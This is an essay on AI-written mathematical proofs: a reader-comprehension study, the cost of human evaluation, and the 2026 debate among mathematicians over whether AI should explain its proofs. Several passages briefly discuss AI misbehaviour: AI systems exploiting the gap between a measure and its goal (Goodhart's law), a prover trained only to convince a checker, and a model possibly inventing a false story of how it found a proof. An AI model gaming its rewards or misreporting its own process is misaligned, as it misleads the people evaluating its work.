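|---|---|
| Why does the proof show that x − 1 > 1? | If x − 1 were 1, the factorization would not rule out a prime |
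| Why does the theorem fail for x = 2? | 2² − 1 = 3, which is prime |
| Could the assumption x > 2 be weaker? | Yes, the conclusion fails only for x = 2 and x = −2 |
| What does this proof share with the proof that xⁿ + 1 is not prime when x > 1 and n is odd and greater than 1? | Both find a factor that is greater than 1 but smaller than the number |

The participants were 16 computer science undergraduates, nearly all of whom had taken a course on proofs. Each studied one pair of theorems with the new system and another pair with a written proof and the Gemini chatbot. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory. An instructor who didn't know which tool they had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and a graduate student marked the other answers from 0 to 3.

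| | Explorable proofs | Written proof and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor's preference, first pair of theorems | 77.5% | 22.5% |
| Instructor's preference, second pair of theorems | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Average correctness of other answers (0–3) | 2.59 | 1.67 |
| Pairs of proof steps put in the right order | 93.2% | 95.1% |

The difference in correctness was large and statistically significant, even with so few participants. On average, participants tried 10.8 examples with the new system but sent the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues think that being able to switch quickly between examples may explain much of the benefit, though the system's novelty could also have made people more engaged.

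The instructor's preferences are harder to interpret. One theorem states that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer two factors to get p = n² + 3n and the inner two to get p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1 = (p + 1)². One participant wrote out this algebra, and another described the same plan in words. The instructor preferred the algebra because the description was imprecise. Precision is a fair criterion for marking an exam, but the description arguably gives the idea of the proof just as well.

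Two graduate students rated some of the descriptions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.82 for detail but only 0.56 for understanding and 0.44 for clarity. This also suggests that questions with definite answers are a safer basis for a score.

Testing what readers can do is also safer than asking them what they think. Kambhamettu and colleagues cite an earlier system called e-Proofs, which used videos to add commentary and visual links to written proofs. Students liked it, but it did not measurably improve their comprehension.

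Both groups in the study read the same written proofs and only the tools differed, so the study doesn't show that these tests can rank different proofs of one theorem. Two proofs that differ as much as the calculator pair might produce an equally large gap. But two accepted proofs from one model will usually be more alike, and detecting a small gap would take many more readers.

### What human tests cost

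To test two tools on two pairs of theorems, Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 16 one-hour sessions, 80 comparisons by a senior academic, and people to write the questions and mark 128 short answers.

Suppose a training reward used eight human readers for each proof, and each reader spent half an hour reading it and answering questions. A group of four proofs of the same theorem would take 16 hours. Training once on 10,000 problems would take 160,000 hours, or about 80 years of full-time work. Each group would also need 32 different people, because anyone who has read one proof of a theorem already knows something about the theorem when they read the next. Training could not use a group's proofs until all 32 readers had finished.

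Human tests are much better suited to checking an automatic signal, such as a student model's score. A developer could take 40 theorems, each with two proofs that Lean accepts, and test which proof in each pair teaches people more. With the same eight readers per proof, this would take 320 hours. Guessing would pick the better proof in at least 28 of the 40 pairs less than 1% of the time. If the automatic signal did that well, the developer could then use it to score millions of proofs.

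Kirchner and colleagues' experiment already had roughly this design. The small checker supplied every reward, and people judged solutions only to test whether the training had helped human judges. At up to 45 seconds each, the 15,983 human judgements took at most about 200 hours.

As with a model judge, though, developers need to test this signal again after training. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version in which the prover earned reward just for convincing the checker. Over several rounds the checker became harder to fool, as intended, but when ten contractors judged solutions from successive rounds, their accuracy did not improve significantly. This was a small pilot with design flaws, so it isn't strong evidence that the training failed, but it shows why developers should test new readers on proofs written after training.

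## The dispute over whether explanation is the AI system's task

Testing readers can show how well a proof explains its theorem, but it can't settle whether the AI system that found the proof should also have to explain it. Mathematicians disagreed about this throughout 2026, most publicly in September. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration opposing AI companies' push to solve famous problems as a benchmark. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

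### Solving problems as a proxy

Tao and 24 other medallists (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI solutions are often rushed out before anyone has isolated the new methods or cited the earlier work behind them. They also think AI's ideas will never become fully part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

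In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao explains how the proxy could fail. Mathematicians have many goals, such as solving problems, building theories and training students. Progress on one usually brought progress on the others, so any of them could stand in for the rest. Tao expects this to break down under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He thinks AI systems are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is meant to measure, and that AI companies profit from results they can advertise.

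Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) objected before the medallists did, in June's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. They wrote that proofs give both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true, and that AI developers like formal mathematics because it can be checked automatically, which provides certainty but not understanding. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, quoted in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration*, called human understanding the goal of mathematical research.

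In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) go further and deny that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a *logical* proof, which a machine can check, from an *intelligible* one, which people can grasp, share and build on. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think a solution needs both. They apply this standard to people too, citing a famous theorem of William Thurston's. According to two critics, his incomplete proofs of it risked blocking further work instead of inspiring it.

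*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, adds an argument about trust. It argues that a proof gives people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's word, and that proofs must be intelligible and shareable to do this. This seems weaker than the argument about understanding, because dozens of people reran the Riemann proof on their own computers and so had to trust the software but not another mathematician. The dispute over whether a checked but opaque proof counts as a "solution" is also partly about words.

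In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues on more practical grounds that answers can't be separated from reasons, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. The calculator numbers are a small example. A reader who knows only that all sixteen are multiples of 37 has no reason to ask what happens in base 12, but reading Proof B would show them what to try.

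### Mathematicians who want the answer

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum of attitudes, from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want to understand and see problems as the means. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having people all along the spectrum, and he worries that the letter tells many of them, himself included, that their temperament is wrong. He has had early access to OpenAI's models and free use of them, but says the company has never paid him.

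If Gowers is right, "mathematicians want explanation" is too simple a basis for a reward. A problem-solver has less use for explanation once AI can solve problems without it. But Gowers does not conclude that understanding no longer matters, and his own story supports the medallists on one point. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between successive cubes:

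1, 8, 27, 64, 125
7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

Each row lists the differences between neighbours in the row above. He found that squares, cubes and higher powers always end in a constant row, which for nth powers is n! (here 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He made no progress on Fermat, but when teachers later covered difference sequences and polynomials, he understood them much better because he had discovered the pattern himself.

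### Explaining a proof after finding it

A different reply to the medallists is that discovery and explanation don't have to happen together. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues this in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks that standards of understanding change. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. They also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. Interpreting an AI system's results may take many mathematicians, and Nguyen thinks this work could be useful because it would force them to decide what is worth understanding.

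This describes well how specialists work. But someone who cites a theorem they haven't digested can usually rely on another person having done so, and there may be no such person for an AI-written proof. The community able to digest these proofs is also small. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a proof becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticized, generalized and absorbed it. They also argue that human attention is too limited to keep up with releases on this scale.

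AI could do some of the interpreting. Letovsky suggests that an opaque proof may have an equivalent, more comprehensible version that the AI system didn't find. His old program for understanding code faced a similar problem. A familiar pattern may appear only after several rewrites, so the program might have to search many equivalent versions of the code. Lean could check every version of a formal proof, so the search wouldn't have to give up correctness.

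How much this could achieve depends on what counts as a rewrite. All sixteen quotients in Proof A are multiples of 33 (for example, 3333 is 33 × 101 and 3993 is 33 × 121), so a program looking for repeated structure could discover that every calculator number is a multiple of 37 × 33 = 1221. This would improve the proof, but it wouldn't explain why the numbers share that factor. They share it because their digits are evenly spaced, a fact Proof A doesn't use. To reach Proof B, a program would need to look for a new proof of the theorem rather than only reorganize Proof A.

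Rewriting can also remove useful signs of difficulty. Tao points out that human authors leave such signs in their proofs, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that these show readers where to slow down. He calls this *natural friction*. A polished AI write-up may present hard and easy steps in the same way, which makes it hard to learn from even though it is easy to read. As an example, Tao says he struggled with Jean Bourgain's papers as a young man, and that the struggle eventually taught him how Bourgain thought.

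This is one expert's recollection, and many readers would have given up on Bourgain. Tao also values rewriting, and considers the slow process by which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" the most valuable stage. But a rewrite can lose information about how someone found the proof and where they got stuck. An AI system could keep that information by recording which lemmas took it the most attempts, though nobody knows how closely a model's difficulties match a reader's.

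In a post two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) listed lessons, insights, collaborations and new problems among the things lost when AI goes straight to the solution. Even the clearest explanation of a company's proof could not restore what people would have learned by working on the problem themselves.

### Who has to write the explanation

People who want explanations disagree about whether a person has to write them. De Toffoli and Duede's definition requires only that mathematicians can understand and use the proof, and they allow that AI might one day provide such a proof. The Oxford mathematician András Juhász takes a similar position in *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to enlarge public understanding of mathematics whether people or AI make the discoveries. He thinks mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand and explore, but shouldn't keep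 problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

Boldt, in contrast, wants people to write the explanations of AI results, because AI systems dwell on routine steps, their proofs often contain subtle mistakes, and experts have a better overview of their field. He acknowledges that the last reason reflects the current stage of AI. The other two could also weaken with time, since Lean already catches many mistakes and Tao expects AI exposition to improve considerably. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, expects AI to eventually surpass people even at turning raw proofs into well-organized theory.

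A more lasting reason is that writing an explanation gives the writer practice and shows that at least one person understands the proof. Gowers's difference sequences suggest that discovering an idea can teach more than reading about it. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026), Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoctoral researcher who has used substantial AI help in a few of his papers, says that this feels different from finding an idea himself. He fears that brilliant results will accumulate while fewer people have the motivation, opportunity or ability to understand them.

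These personal accounts suggest that people can learn why a theorem is true from any clear explanation, whoever wrote it, but that learning to find the next theorem probably takes practice that reading can't replace. Rewarding explanatory quality could help people understand why theorems are true, but their ability to find new ones depends on how mathematicians train students and divide work between people and machines.

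### What mathematicians have rewarded

Some mathematicians think their colleagues are blaming AI companies for the profession's own priorities. Zibrowius (2026), in *Disgusted by AI?*, argues that mathematicians have always valued being first above everything else. They can get a job by proving a new theorem but only a compliment for explaining an old one. They rarely apply for grants to find a proof of a known result that is easier to understand. Even the Leiden Declaration, he notes, bases merit on credit for discoveries. In his view, AI companies have taken this existing culture to its extreme.

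In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis had described the same culture in April and explained why it lasted. Judging people by their theorems was fairly objective and helped to prevent nepotism. It also rewarded understanding indirectly, because solving a hard problem almost always required new concepts. Bessis built his reputation on a proof of a classical conjecture, but he thinks his real achievement was the definitions that made the proof possible. AI breaks the connection between solving problems and creating concepts because it may solve a problem without producing concepts that anyone else can use.

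Zibrowius's evidence and the medallists' argument are therefore compatible. Mathematicians could reward theorems while valuing understanding, just as AI developers reward correctness because they can check it. But the profession's complaint would be more convincing if hiring committees had rewarded good explanations all along. Letovsky sees the complaint as another case of changing the standard after a machine meets it. That seems unfair to people like Thurston, who said decades before AI could prove theorems that understanding was the goal, but it is understandable given what universities rewarded.

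Bessis's main example shows what happens when the reward goes only to the first result. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for work on the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Members of the Mathlib community were partway through a multiyear project to formalize that work when a company, Math Inc, used AI to finish first. Its proof has 200,000 lines and, according to Bessis, no structure that other projects can easily build on. Someone could still turn it into good library mathematics, but Math Inc already had the credit for the first formalization, and Bessis thinks there was no reward left for cleaning it up.

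### Publication rules as rewards

Several proposals would change what mathematicians get credit for, and Tao's is the simplest. He thinks nobody should publish a result unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper attribution. He regards a proof that no person can explain as incomplete, even if a proof checker has accepted it. This is stricter than a gated reward, because a correct proof that nobody can explain earns no credit.

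In training, a reward this strict could discourage proofs that a model can find but not yet explain. The same standard makes more sense for journals, because referees' time is scarce and a rejected proof isn't lost. The test is also hard to cheat. Authors could have an AI system coach them for the talk, but if they can then answer an expert's questions, they understand the proof, which is the purpose of the rule.

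Boldt would go further, requiring authors to supply a formal proof, the exact prompts, and details of the model and the software around it, along with a human explanation. He anticipates the objection that this is unfair because other mathematicians face no such demands. He replies that people who report AI results have done much less work, and that referees need protection from a flood of quickly produced papers. The Leiden Declaration makes a milder proposal, suggesting that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that AI produces. Some mathematicians already hold themselves to similar standards. According to Jiang and colleagues, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer checks AI output adversarially, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words.

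These rules make explanation a condition of publishing. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes rewarding it directly by giving academic credit for *motivated explanations*, which answer the question "how would you think of that?" A motivated explanation introduces a definition only after the reader has seen the problem it solves, whereas a proof can begin with the definition. The explanation may also start with an idea that is slightly wrong and then correct it. Sanderson points out that Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing a large guide to mathematics, and said that winning a Fields Medal made him feel freer to do so.

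Sanderson accepts that there will never be a tool like Lean for checking motivated explanations, but he suggests asking of each new idea whether it is clear where the idea comes from. He thinks the answer is close to a yes or no. This test is much like Morris's standard for motivated proofs, and a model judge could try to apply it. A model might respond by inventing a story about how it found the proof. That might be acceptable if the reader could have followed the route it describes, because Sanderson likes what the physicist Michael Nielsen calls "discovery fiction", a plausible route to an idea that nobody has to have taken.

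Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes almost the opposite way of assigning credit. He would subtract every part of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and credit what remains, such as choosing the problem, creating concepts or organizing a theory. Guo's rule fits well with Sanderson's proposal as long as AI explains badly. If AI learns to explain well, the rule would stop rewarding many human explanations, and people would have less reason to practise writing them.

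### What AI companies publish

AI companies have been inconsistent about helping readers. For the unit-distance conjecture in May, OpenAI released a record of the model's reasoning but, as Boldt notes, did not reveal the exact model or prompt. For the cycle double cover conjecture in July, it published the full two-page prompt and a Lean proof. Boldt praises this because the prompt contained techniques that readers could learn from, such as having some agents check the work of others.

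The October release went less well. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, found tremendous ideas in the 722 manuscripts but called the manuscripts "atrociously written", and some of them were wrong. OpenAI had already shown in 2024 that it could train a model to write solutions that people find easier to check, so AI companies have some way to address poor writing. Tao (2026) also complains that the companies don't disclose their failures or how they reached their solutions. In a one-sentence post, Tao (2026) suggested that companies compete to announce new mathematical insights instead of solutions, but he didn't say how anyone would judge such a contest.

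Calegari thinks mathematicians should concentrate on hiring, publishing and training, which they control far more than they do trillion-dollar companies. But this leaves open who should pay for explaining the companies' results. If an expert needs two weeks to understand one manuscript well enough to give Tao's talk, the October release would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 years of one person's work. A large company could hire 28 experts for a year, but volunteers would get little credit for explaining theorems that someone else had already announced.

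Tao's rule would make authors bear this cost if they wanted to publish in a journal. OpenAI released its manuscripts without waiting for journal publication, so the rule would not have stopped it. A company that only wants publicity can ignore such rules, but one that wants mathematicians to use its results has a reason to pay people to explain them or to train its models to do so.
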